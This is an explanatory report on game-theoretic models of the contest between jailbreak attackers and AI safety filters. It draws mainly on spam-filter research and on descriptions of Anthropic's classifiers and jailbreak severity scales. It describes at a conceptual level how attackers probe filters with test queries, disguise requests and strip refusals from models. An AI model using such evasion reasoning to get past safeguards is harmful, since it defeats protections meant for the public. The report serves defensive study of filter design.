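# Game-theoretic models of the contest between jailbreak attackers and AI safety filters

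## What are an AI safeguard, a jailbreak and a Stackelberg game?

A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI system from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the harmful help anyway. The companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) add safeguards to them, other people look for jailbreaks, and each side adapts to the other. Game theory is the mathematics of situations like this, where the result of one party's choice depends on another's. Researchers applied it to filters and the people who evade them long before these chatbots existed, usually with email spam as the example. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace that work to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues. Game models of jailbreaking began to appear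 in 2025.

### The developer's safeguards

Developers use several safeguards at once. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, sorts them by stage. During training, a developer can remove dangerous material from the data or teach the model to refuse harmful requests. It can then add filters to the finished product and, after release, monitor the system for misuse. Every safeguard has weaknesses, so developers combine several in the hope that one will stop what another lets through. This approach, usually called defence-in-depth, works only to the extent that the safeguards have different weaknesses.

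Most of the game models are about filters. A filter is a classifier, usually a smaller AI system, that labels messages as acceptable or not and blocks the unacceptable ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built a pair of filters at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. One reads the user's request. The other scores the answer while the model is still writing it, and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. They put a check that uses less computing in front of it, and in one version only about a tenth of the traffic went on to the classifier.

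The developer sets the threshold, and a stricter filter blocks more harmless messages along with the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means that the company's filters block some requests it believes are harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin larger than ever before for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills that it released in June 2026. It was stricter still in biology, where at launch it blocked almost all questions and sent them to a less capable model.

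### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. In Anthropic's classification, a minor jailbreak only unlocks something inside the safety margin, which was probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain.

Sharma and colleagues give three reasons to worry most about universal jailbreaks. A person without expertise can't check the answers, so the jailbreak has to be reliable. Making something dangerous takes many steps, so the jailbreak has to work on nearly all of the questions that come up. And general knowledge isn't enough, so the answers have to be detailed. In their test, an attack counted as universal if it got answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail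 that an unprotected model would give. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions, and kept a separate label, "high-risk vulnerability", for attacks that got answers to more than five of them at that level of detail. Testers can therefore find an attack that gets answers to most of the questions without finding a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic doesn't expect to stop every jailbreak. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, it says it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to shut down the ones that succeed. This is close to the language of game theory because it concerns the attacker's costs and rewards.

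### What each side gains and loses

How much an attacker gains from a jailbreak depends on what other tools are available. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks they work on, how little effort it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to obtain. In one example, someone jailbreaks a model into finding Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but the same jailbreak rates zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November.

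The attacker must weigh this gain against the evasion cost, which is whatever they spend or give up to get past the filter. Part of it is time, skill and money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts this part under $300 for two of the four models tested. Another part is lost quality, because disguising a request can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, first plain and then under two disguises. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the milder disguise removed about half of the model's edge over guessing, and the harsher one about 85%. Because the loss depends on the disguise, an attacker has a reason to keep looking for a milder one.

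The developer loses if a jailbreak leads to harm, but the filter also uses computing power and blocks some legitimate messages (false positives) whether or not anyone attacks. Sharma and colleagues' filters added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 messages in a million. Cunningham and colleagues' newer system flagged 0.05%, or 500 in a million, and needed far less computing. Some of those messages were presumably harmful, so the number of false positives should be a little lower.

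These numbers are small, but both filters cover weapons topics that few users ask about. Filtering cybersecurity requests is harder because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Bianco (2026), writing for Cisco's security group Talos in *The safety penalty*, complains that restrictive models delay security teams during incidents while their adversaries work without such limits. This is a vendor's view, but Anthropic also reports that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. Because stricter filters can also block legitimate requests, a refusal rate on harmful requests means little alone. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) therefore introduces an index that also scores models on whether they answer harmless requests.

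The balance between the two errors differs from that in spam filtering. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011) point out in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* that for an email provider, losing a customer's legitimate message can be the serious mistake, while a missed spam message uses some processing and storage. Missing a single request for help with biological weapons could be catastrophic, so an AI developer may reasonably accept a false positive rate that would ruin an email service.

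### The vocabulary of games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other players choose.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models jailbreaking as a zero-sum game in which a successful jailbreak gives the attacker +1 and the defender −1, and any other outcome gives both 0. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models decisions about releasing AI systems, likewise counts the damage from an attack as the defender's loss and the adversary's gain. A cautious player in a zero-sum game can choose the minimax strategy, the one whose worst possible outcome is least bad for that player.

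Real jailbreaking is not quite zero-sum. In Han and Zhu's payoffs, the defender loses nothing when it blocks a message, so it could avoid all losses by blocking everything, but no company could sell such a product. The defender can also lose much more than the attacker gains. On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models already on the market could find the same software flaws, so an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the jailbreak, while Anthropic lost almost three weeks of business from its newest model. Zero-sum games are still a useful first approximation because they are easy to solve, but Brückner and colleagues warn that they tend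 to be too pessimistic, since a fraudster wants to make money, not to make the filter perform as badly as possible.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It suits games in which both players choose at the same time, without seeing the other's move. A game may have no Nash equilibrium, or it may have several. Brückner and colleagues note that if each player acts on a different equilibrium, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both.

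In a Stackelberg game, a leader first commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and chooses a best response. The leader anticipates this response when choosing its strategy.

Researchers usually model the filter as the leader. A deployed filter treats the same kind of message in the same way until the developer updates it, and anyone with an account can send messages and see which ones get through. The attacker can therefore study the filter before choosing an attack. The order of moves represents different things in different papers. For Han and Zhu, it is the order of turns within a single conversation, where the AI model replies and the attacker then writes the next message. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), the defender commits to a budget for finding and repairing weaknesses, and the attacker then decides how much effort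 to put into searching for one.

The textbook version assumes that the follower sees everything, which is unrealistic. Brückner and colleagues observe that email providers don't publish full descriptions of their security measures, and Sharma and colleagues deliberately left details of their classifiers out of their paper. In a zero-sum game the assumption is at least a safe one, because a filter that limits the losses from a fully informed attacker does no worse against one who knows less. Rios Insua and colleagues raise the more basic objection that most of these models also assume each side knows the other's payoffs, which people who attack security systems try to hide. A developer who misjudges what attackers want will predict the wrong best response.

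### A game with two disguises

A small zero-sum game shows how commitment works. An attacker can hide a harmful request in disguise A or disguise B. If the request gets through, disguise A gives the attacker a fully useful answer, worth 1, and disguise B gives a somewhat less useful one, worth 0.5. The filter can watch for only one disguise, which it always catches, and a caught request is worth 0. The table gives the attacker's gain, which is also the developer's loss.

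| | Attacker uses A | Attacker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter watches A** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Filter watches B** | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the developer has to commit openly to one choice. If the filter watches A, the attacker's best response is B, which gains the attacker 0.5. If the filter watches B, the best response is A, which gains 1. The developer works this out in advance, so it sets the filter to watch A and loses 0.5.

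In this solution, the attacker always uses B, and B always gets through the filter. The filter still halves the damage, because without it the attacker would use A, the better disguise. Neither the number of blocked attacks, which would be zero, nor the attacker's success rate, which would be 100%, would show this reduction.

This solution depends on the developer committing to its choice. Once the attacker has settled on B, the developer would rather watch B, so the solution is not a Nash equilibrium. Neither is any other pair of fixed choices in the table. A filter that picks at random which disguise to watch can do better than 0.5.

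### Four meanings of "long-run equilibrium"

People who ask where the contest between attackers and filters will end up may have any of four outcomes in mind.

1. **The attacker is deterred.** Attacking costs more than it is expected to yield, so a rational attacker doesn't try. In the game above, suppose every attempt also costs the attacker 0.6. With the filter watching A, the best remaining attack yields 0.5, and it is better to stay at home. Majumdar and Chavan derive a condition of this kind, which the defender meets by finding and repairing weaknesses fast enough.
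2. **Attacks continue at a steady success rate.** Deterrence may be possible but cost more than the harm it would prevent, and in that case Majumdar and Chavan find that the defender does better to stop short of it. A steady rate can be low and still matter. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a 5.7% chance that one attempt breaks the chemical-weapons safeguards of Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model from November 2026. If attempts were independent, which they probably aren't, ten of them would succeed at least once about 44% of the time.
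3. **The two sides cycle.** Attackers find a way through, the developer closes it, attackers find another, and nothing settles. Strictly speaking this is the absence of an equilibrium, but it may be a lasting pattern all the same, and Rios Insua and colleagues describe research on attacks and defences as an arms race of this sort.
4. **The filter fails altogether.** Attackers get what they want whatever the developer does. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) finds a critical weakness on the defender's side in its basic game. The weakness depends on the rules, however: when the defender can mislead the attacker about how well different attacks work, the attacker's advantage disappears as the defender's capacity grows.

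The rest of this report sorts evidence from the models, spam and jailbreaking by these four outcomes, which can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Cycling can look like a steady success rate when averaged over a long enough period, and a developer who detects no attacks may have deterred every attacker or may be missing every attack.

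## What should a filter do if it expects attackers to adapt?

A filter learns from old messages that its developer has labelled acceptable or unacceptable. This works as long as new messages resemble the old ones, but once a filter is running, attackers change their messages until some get through. Researchers call the study of this problem adversarial classification, and almost all the early papers on it use email spam as their example.

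The simplest precaution is to make the filter stricter, and a small example shows what that costs.

### A stricter threshold

Many spam filters give each message a score. Each word raises or lowers the score, and the filter blocks any message that scores above a threshold. Suppose a spam message scores 3, and delivery adds 5 to the spammer's payoff. The spammer can add innocent words, each of which lowers the score by 1.5 but also lowers the payoff by 1 because it dilutes the sales pitch.

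With the threshold at 0, the spammer has to lower the score by 3. That takes two words, which cost 2 and leave a profit of 3. To deter the spammer, the developer has to make the disguise cost as much as delivery is worth. Five words cost 5 and lower the score by 7.5, so the threshold has to be 3 − 7.5 = −4.5 or lower. At exactly −4.5 the spammer would break even, and the example assumes that the spammer then doesn't bother.

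The filter now also blocks every legitimate message that scores above −4.5. How many it blocks depends on the mail. The last column of the table gives the result if legitimate scores follow a bell curve with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Threshold | Words needed | Spammer's profit | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.02% |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 2.3% |
| −1.5 | 3 | 2 | 10.6% |
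| −3 | 4 | 1 | 30.9% |
| −4.5 | 5 | 0 | 59.9% |

No email service could block 60% of its customers' legitimate mail. The middle thresholds aren't attractive either, because the filter blocks more and more legitimate mail while this spam still gets through every time. The developer's only gain is that the spammer sends a weaker message and earns less.

In this calculation, the spammer can add fractions of a word. If only whole words count, any threshold below −3 forces the spammer to add a fifth word, which is enough to remove the profit. The filter still blocks about 31% of legitimate mail.

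### Recognising the disguise

A developer who knows how spammers disguise their messages can look for the disguise. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) shows how to do this for naive Bayes, the standard type of spam filter at the time. For each word, a naive Bayes filter compares how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. It then adds up these logarithms, treating each word as independent evidence (hence "naive"), and the total gives the odds that the message is spam.

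The right threshold depends on how bad the two kinds of error are. In the experiments, the filter's owner scored 1 for a correct decision, −1 for a missed spam message, and −10, −100 or −1,000 for a false positive. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the filter should block a message that is more than about 85% likely to be spam. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold rises to 99.8%.

The spammer moves next. In the model, the spammer knows everything about this filter and looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings a message under the threshold, then makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth. Finding the exact cheapest set can take very long when many changes are possible, but a good approximation took at most half a second per message.

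Then the developer rebuilds the filter. For each incoming message, the new filter finds the original spam messages whose easiest disguise would be exactly this one. It adds up the probabilities of those originals and uses the sum in place of the old estimate of how likely a spammer is to send such a message. In the example with the threshold at 0, the spam always arrives with two innocent words added and a score of exactly 0. The new filter can block messages that fit this pattern and let most other mail through.

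Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered. In one version, the spammer lost 1 point for each added word, and in another, 1 point for each word replaced with a synonym. In a third, the spammer lost 0.1 points for each added character. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through when the penalty for a false positive was 10 points.

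| Spammer's disguise | Ordinary filter | Rebuilt filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, paid by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When spammers added words to their messages, the ordinary filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it, and rebuilding the filter completely reversed the damage. The damage from synonyms was harder to reverse. The rebuilt filter also had fewer false positives, with none against added words and one against synonyms, compared with two for the ordinary filter. The spammers' disguises helped because once all spammers use them, a message that looks like plain spam is probably legitimate.

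These results overstate how well the rebuilt filter works, because it gets the last move. The spammer in the model disguises messages to get past the old filter and doesn't suspect that there is a new one. A spammer who suspected a new filter would choose different words. When the researchers let the two sides continue taking turns, the filter's performance kept swinging between two values.

### Keeping the filter secret

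Real spammers rarely know a filter's exact weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how much this protects the filter. The attacker in their model can only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with one message that gets through and one that doesn't, and wants to get an ideal sales pitch past the filter with as few changes as possible.

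They proved two results for linear filters, the family that includes naive Bayes, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the score. If features can take any value, the attacker can get as close as they like to the easiest possible disguise with a manageable number of queries (one that grows polynomially with the number of features). If features are only present or absent, as words are, and every change is equally difficult, the attacker can find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker can do this without reconstructing the filter, even though working out whether a given feature affects the score can be computationally infeasible.

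Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and set both to block 10% of legitimate mail. Against the naive Bayes filter, an attacker who tried only the 1,000 most common English words typically needed 25,000 queries and changed 34 words. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attacker needed only 23 changes but 261,000 queries. More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and none were more than 50% above it. These figures exclude runs in which the attack never got started, which were 16% for this filter and 28% for the other.

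Secrecy therefore makes an attack harder, and the developer has some control over how much harder. Sending 25,000 test messages is easy if accounts are free, but hard if the provider closes an account after a few dozen blocked messages. AI developers' bans for misuse should make testing harder in the same way. It is less clear how often an attacker would have to repeat the tests, because Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still be useful after the developer retrains it.

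The comparison between the two filters may matter more. The second filter, a maximum entropy model, learned from the same mail and blocked the same share of legitimate messages, but an attacker using the list of common words typically got past it with 12 changes instead of 34. It had given large weights to more words, so a few changes altered a message's score a lot.

### Training against the expected response

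If attackers can test a filter, its developer can plan for how they will adapt. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models spam filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which the developer commits to a filter first and senders then respond to it. The developer should therefore train the filter on the mail that senders would write in response to its weights, which will differ from the archived mail.

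The trouble is that this response depends on the weights, and the weights are what the training is supposed to find. The result is one optimisation problem with another inside it, which mathematicians call a bilevel problem. With all messages counting equally, it looks like this:

- The developer chooses the weights *w* to minimise the average of L(*w*·*x′*, *y*), plus (*a*/2)|*w*|².
- Given *w*, the senders turn each message *x* into the version *x′* that minimises M(*w*·*x′*) + (*b*/2)|*x′* − *x*|².

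Here *w*·*x′* is the score of the altered message and *y* is its true label. L measures the filter's error, and M measures the sender's loss, which rises with the score. The number *a* sets the penalty for large weights, which keeps the filter from fitting quirks of the training data. The number *b* sets the penalty for altering a message, so it corresponds to the evasion cost.

Bilevel problems are hard to solve even when every formula in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer simplified this one by assuming that features can take any value. The senders' best response is then to move each message in a straight line against the filter's weights. In the version that did best in the tests, this lowers the score by *p*|*w*|²/*b*, where *p* is close to 1 for messages that still look like spam after the change and close to 0 for those that look innocent. Innocent-looking messages hardly change.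 The others change more if the penalty for altering them is small, and their scores also fall further if the weights are large, which fits what Lowd and Meek saw with their second filter.

One equation per message now describes the response, so standard software can find a solution, though it may not be the best one. Researchers are still working on faster methods, most recently in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026).

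Brückner and Scheffer tested whether such a filter would still work on later email. They used four collections, the largest with 169,612 emails gathered by a service provider between June 2007 and April 2010. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of a collection, then ran it on all the later messages, divided into 20 successive periods. They compared filters by F-measure, which is high only if a filter catches most of the spam and most of what it catches is spam.

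Over the 80 periods, the best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than logistic regression, a standard classifier, in 57 and significantly worse in 5. The corresponding counts were 69 and 6 against a support vector machine, another standard classifier, and 48 and 9 against a zero-sum version of the same filter. The last result supports the criticism that zero-sum models are too pessimistic about attackers.

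How much a developer would gain in practice is less certain. In the one collection that covered only three months, the ordinary filters did almost as well, presumably because the spam had hardly changed. The advantage also shrank when all the filters had more messages to learn from, so a large provider that retrains on fresh mail every day should gain less than these counts suggest. The later spam in these collections had adapted to the filters people were using at the time, and no spammer had ever tested a message against the Stackelberg filter. So the experiment is good evidence that the filter keeps working as spam changes over time, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand an attacker who was studying it.

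### If both sides move at once

In the game that Brückner and colleagues published in 2012, both sides choose at the same time. The costs have the same form as before, but the solution is a Nash equilibrium. This model fits a spammer who can't test the filter. It also fits a developer who keeps retraining on whatever the spammers send, so that the two sides play the same game repeatedly.

Playing an equilibrium is safe only if there is exactly one. Brückner and colleagues show that at least one exists if both sides' losses are smooth and convex (shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips), the penalties for large weights and large alterations are strongly convex, and both sides choose from bounded, convex sets of options. For the equilibrium to be unique, the two losses must also have the same curvature, the penalties *a* and *b* must be large enough in combination, and the costs of different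 messages must meet a further technical condition. For the logistic version with all messages weighted equally, *a* × *b* ≥ 1 is enough. Roughly speaking, the smaller the penalty on senders for altering messages, the larger the developer's penalty for large weights must be. These conditions replace a set from 2009, after Kanzow, one of the three authors, found a flaw in the earlier proof.

The bound was stricter than necessary. When the researchers set *a* × *b* to a quarter of the required value, their algorithms still reached the same equilibrium every time. At even lower values, some runs failed to converge or reached different equilibria.

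A filter designed for attackers who adapt does worse than an ordinary one if they don't. Brückner and colleagues measured this by testing each filter on unaltered mail and on mail altered as the equilibrium predicts. On the service provider's mail, ordinary logistic regression had an F-measure of 0.957 on unaltered mail and 0.912 on altered mail, while the Nash filter had 0.924 and 0.925. The Nash filter therefore loses 0.033 if nobody adapts and gains 0.013 if they do, so it is the better choice only if the chance that senders adapt is above about 72%. On a collection of mailing-list messages, that threshold is about 14%. The trade-off evidently depends a lot on the mail, and the altered messages came from the model itself, which should favour the Nash filter.

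On real email from later periods, the Stackelberg filter beat the Nash filter in 16 periods and lost in 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. The order of moves hardly affected accuracy. The better reason to prefer the Stackelberg filter is that it needs fewer assumptions. It still makes sense if there are several equilibria or the attacker has been testing the filter.

### Features that are costly to fake

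In all of these models, the filter does better when disguises cost more. The developer can raise that cost by choosing which features the filter uses. In the threshold example, suppose the spammer can no longer lower the score with innocent words and has to fake features that cost 3 each instead of 1. Spending 5 now lowers the score by only 2.5, so a threshold of 0.5 is enough to deter the spammer. With the same bell curve as before, the filter would block 1.2% of legitimate mail instead of 60%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because a filter that ignores easily faked features also loses whatever real information they carried.

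*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) turns this idea into a general rule. Its setting is broader than attack and defence, since the people being classified may deserve to be accepted, and they may spend money or effort to change their features whether or not they deserve it. In its school admissions example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but if schools selected on it, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

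The school publishes its rule, and each family then decides whether to pay to change its features. Hardt and colleagues assume that every set of features has a price, that moving to a more expensive set costs the difference, and that moving to a cheaper one is free. Under this assumption, the school can do no better than to judge families by the price of their features alone. Families can switch between two equally expensive sets for free, so it is pointless to accept one and reject the other. The school should then raise the minimum price it accepts by as much as a family would pay to get in. If a place is worth 100 books to a family, and the school wants the families that had at least 200 to begin with, it should ask for 300. When prices don't have this structure, even finding a near-optimal rule can be computationally infeasible.

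The deterrent threshold in the spam example is set the same way, at the original score of 3 minus the 7.5 points by which the spammer can profitably change it. In the school example, a family with 200 books can buy another 100, so the higher bar keeps out only the families it is meant to keep out, although the others waste money on books. But most people who write ordinary emails don't adjust them to suit a filter, as Brückner and Scheffer also point out, so an email provider that raises the bar loses some legitimate mail.

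Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that spammers could easily change the number of words and capital letters, but would find it hard to gain followers and would lose customers if they removed links or phone numbers. When they simulated spammers who responded to the classifier, their method was more accurate than a support vector machine once the spammers made even small changes. This was still true when they had noticeably misjudged how burdensome each change was for spammers.

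A feature can thus be hard to fake because it takes money or effort to get, as followers do, or because the message is less useful without it, as with a link. The second kind seems especially relevant to AI. The disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested made Claude Opus 4's answers much less accurate. A filter that reads the model's answers checks the very thing the attacker wants, so garbling an answer to hide it also makes it worse for the attacker. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which is about attackers who modify a model to remove its refusals, includes this loss in a Stackelberg game by subtracting both lost capability and the resources spent on the attack from the attacker's payoff.

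### What the results take for granted

These models assume that the developer knows how large a penalty the attacker incurs for a disguise. A wrong estimate can matter a great deal. If the spammer's penalty for an innocent word is 0.5 and not 1, the threshold needed to deter the spammer falls from −4.5 to −12. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the penalty by testing their filter with different values of *b* on mail slightly newer than its training data. Changing *b* made almost no difference on that mail, although it did on later mail, and they concluded that the penalty is difficult to estimate in advance. The robustness that Hardt and colleagues found is encouraging, but they tested it with simulated spammers.

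Most of the models also have a single type of attacker. Dalvi and colleagues model one spammer with one set of costs, and Brückner and Scheffer merge all senders, honest and dishonest, into one player. If delivery is worth 10 to some spammers, a threshold of −4.5 lets them through and deters only the others. Variety among attackers can also help the filter, because moderate thresholds that looked useless against a single spammer can deter spammers with less to gain. At a threshold of 0, for example, the disguise costs 2, which deters anyone for whom delivery is worth 2 or less.

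Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, allow for many attackers by treating each spam message in the training data as what one attacker would ideally send. An exact solution is slow to compute, so they also propose a simpler procedure. The developer trains a filter, computes each attacker's best disguise against it, adds the disguised messages to the training data and retrains, repeating this until no new disguises turn up. This took 5 to 20 rounds in their experiments. The procedure works with any type of classifier, and the resulting filters did nearly as well as the exact solution.

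Finally, the list of features is fixed, so an attacker in the model can change only what the filter already measures, and the penalty for each change is fixed in advance. Brückner and Scheffer also need features that can take any value. Li and Vorobeychik object to this because a word is either in an email or not. Their own model is more realistic in this respect, and it lets an attacker swap a word for a synonym with little penalty. But someone still has to list the synonyms, and an attacker may think of a disguise that isn't listed. Dalvi and colleagues expected that people would always have to step in when this happened, for example by adding features between rounds.

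## Does the contest between filter and attacker settle down?

When Dalvi and colleagues let a filter and a spammer take turns, the filter's performance kept alternating between two values. The game with two disguises, in which the filter can watch for only one at a time, shows how this can happen and what would stop it. Disguise A is worth 1 to the attacker if it gets through, and disguise B is worth 0.5.

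### Answering the last move

Suppose the filter watches A. The attacker switches to B and gains 0.5 per request. The developer moves the filter to B, so the attacker goes back to A and gains 1 per request. Then the developer moves the filter back to A, and both sides are where they started. Each side has made the best response to the other's last move, and the cycle will repeat forever.

The attacker's average gain depends on how quickly each side reacts to the other. If both take equally long, the average is (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.375, which is better for the developer than the 0.5 it would lose by leaving the filter on A permanently. If the developer takes twice as long as the attacker, the average rises to 0.5, so updating the filter is no better than leaving it on A.

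### Choosing at random

The developer can do better by randomly choosing which disguise the filter watches for on each request. The table shows the attacker's expected gain when the developer does this.

| How often the filter watches A | Gain from A | Gain from B | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4/5 of the time | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2/3 of the time | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
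| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At two-thirds, both disguises give the attacker the same expected payoff, at most 1/3. The developer could even publish the two-thirds figure, as long as nobody can predict the individual draws.

For a Nash equilibrium the attacker has to randomise too, using disguise A a third of the time. The developer then loses 1/3 whichever disguise the filter watches for, so neither side can gain by changing. The attacker's success rate is steady at five-ninths of requests, which is high even though the filter has removed two-thirds of the harm.

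### Predicting the end state

Real attackers have far more than two disguises. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, asked where such a contest would end, without working through every round. In their opening example, malware sends spam from someone's computer, and a detector raises an alarm if the computer sends too many emails a day. The attacker responds by sending fewer. Both sides eventually stop adjusting, because sending even fewer emails would lose the attacker too much business and a lower alarm threshold would flag too many ordinary computers.

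Their model is a Stackelberg game in which the spammer leads, whereas the developer leads in Brückner and Scheffer's one-round game. The developer decides beforehand which features to measure. The spammer then picks a way of altering spam, T, and the developer retunes the filter to be as good as possible against T. Since the spammer foresees this, the best choice is the T that maximises

W(T) = the average profit per spam message, counting 0 for each message that the retuned filter blocks.

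The attacker's profit from a message falls by a fixed penalty for each unit of change made to it. This penalty can end the contest, because at some point further disguise loses the attacker more profit than it saves.

A best T exists if the set of possible alterations is compact (roughly, limited in range and including its end points) and W is continuous (it never jumps). Continuity can fail. If a spammer can make spam statistically identical to legitimate mail, the filter can only pass everything or block everything, and the spammer's profit may jump at the point where the two become identical.

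There is usually no formula for W, so Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues estimate it. For a given T, they generate altered spam, retrain the filter and average the profit from the messages that pass. They then try a similar T and keep it if the profit is higher. They sometimes keep a worse one too, though less often as the search goes on, so that the search doesn't get stuck at a local best. This technique, simulated annealing, is slow when there are many features, so in those cases they optimise each feature separately as a shortcut.

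In one simulation with a single feature, the filter misclassified 0.2% of messages at first, but almost 20% at equilibrium when alterations carried no penalty. Small penalties barely changed the equilibrium error. It fell sharply only after the penalty passed a threshold, and beyond a certain point raising the penalty further made little difference.

A filter's early results are therefore a poor guide to which features are worth measuring. The next table compares three features, each used alone, when half of all messages are spam and the spammer earns 1 for each undisguised spam message that gets through. The initial error rates follow from the distributions that Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues assumed.

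| Gap between average spam and legitimate mail | Penalty per unit of change | Initial error | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The feature that initially best separates spam from legitimate mail ends up the least useful, because spammers can change it freely. The feature that is hardest to fake carries too little information to begin with. The best choice is the feature that falls between these two, both in how informative it is at first and in how hard it is to fake.

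For yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a certain word, the filter can fail completely. In a simulation where 80% of the mail was spam and a false positive counted as six times as bad as missed spam, spammers imitated legitimate mail so closely that the filter's best response was to let everything through. When a false positive counted as only three times as bad, the filter still worked, but about two-thirds of the spam got past it.

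When attacks look exactly like harmless requests, whether a filter should let them all through depends on how common attacks are and how much harm a miss does compared with a false positive. If one request in a million is dangerous, an AI developer should let all the indistinguishable requests through if a miss does less than about a million times the harm of a false positive, and block them all if it does more. Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 looks like a mild version of blocking them all.

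The researchers also tried their method on 5,850 loan applications from an online lender. A standard classifier judged 90% of them correctly. The researchers then altered the bad applications as their model predicted, and accuracy fell to about 61% if applicants could lie for free and 72% if improving certain features, such as the credit score, cost $500 per step. Penalties between $300 and $600 gave similar results, which is reassuring for a developer who can only guess at evasion costs. However, the 90% is probably too high, because the researchers had created many of the bad applications by worsening the figures in applications that the lender had removed. The applicants' responses to the classifier were also simulated.

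In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, a shorter paper on the same model, Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton state that once the two sides reach the equilibrium, neither will change strategy again, however many more rounds they play. This holds only if the spammer is patient, because a spammer can usually profit for a while by changing the messages again after the developer retunes the filter. A patient spammer refrains only because the filter would catch up. When thousands of spammers compete, each has good reason to take the quick profit.

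### Random thresholds

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio let the defender use any filter or any random mixture of filters. A filter can allow or block each user behaviour, so *n* possible behaviours give 2ⁿ possible filters, or about 10³⁰ for 100 behaviours.

In the game Dritsoula and colleagues study, a user is an attacker with probability *p*. An attack with reward *r* gives the attacker *r*, minus *c* if the defender detects it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus *f* for each false positive. They prove that the defender can consider only *n* + 1 filters without doing worse, each of which blocks every behaviour worth more than some threshold to an attacker.

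In most cases no single threshold is stable, because attackers would stay just below it and the defender would then want to lower it. At equilibrium, the defender draws the threshold at random from a range, so that each extra unit of reward raises the chance of detection by 1/*c*, where *c* is the penalty for detection. The extra unit then raises the attacker's expected penalty by exactly 1, which cancels the gain, so no attack in the range is better than another. In one example, an attacker can access a server up to 100 times, each access is worth 1 and the penalty for detection is 120, so each further access in the range adds 1/120 to the chance of detection.

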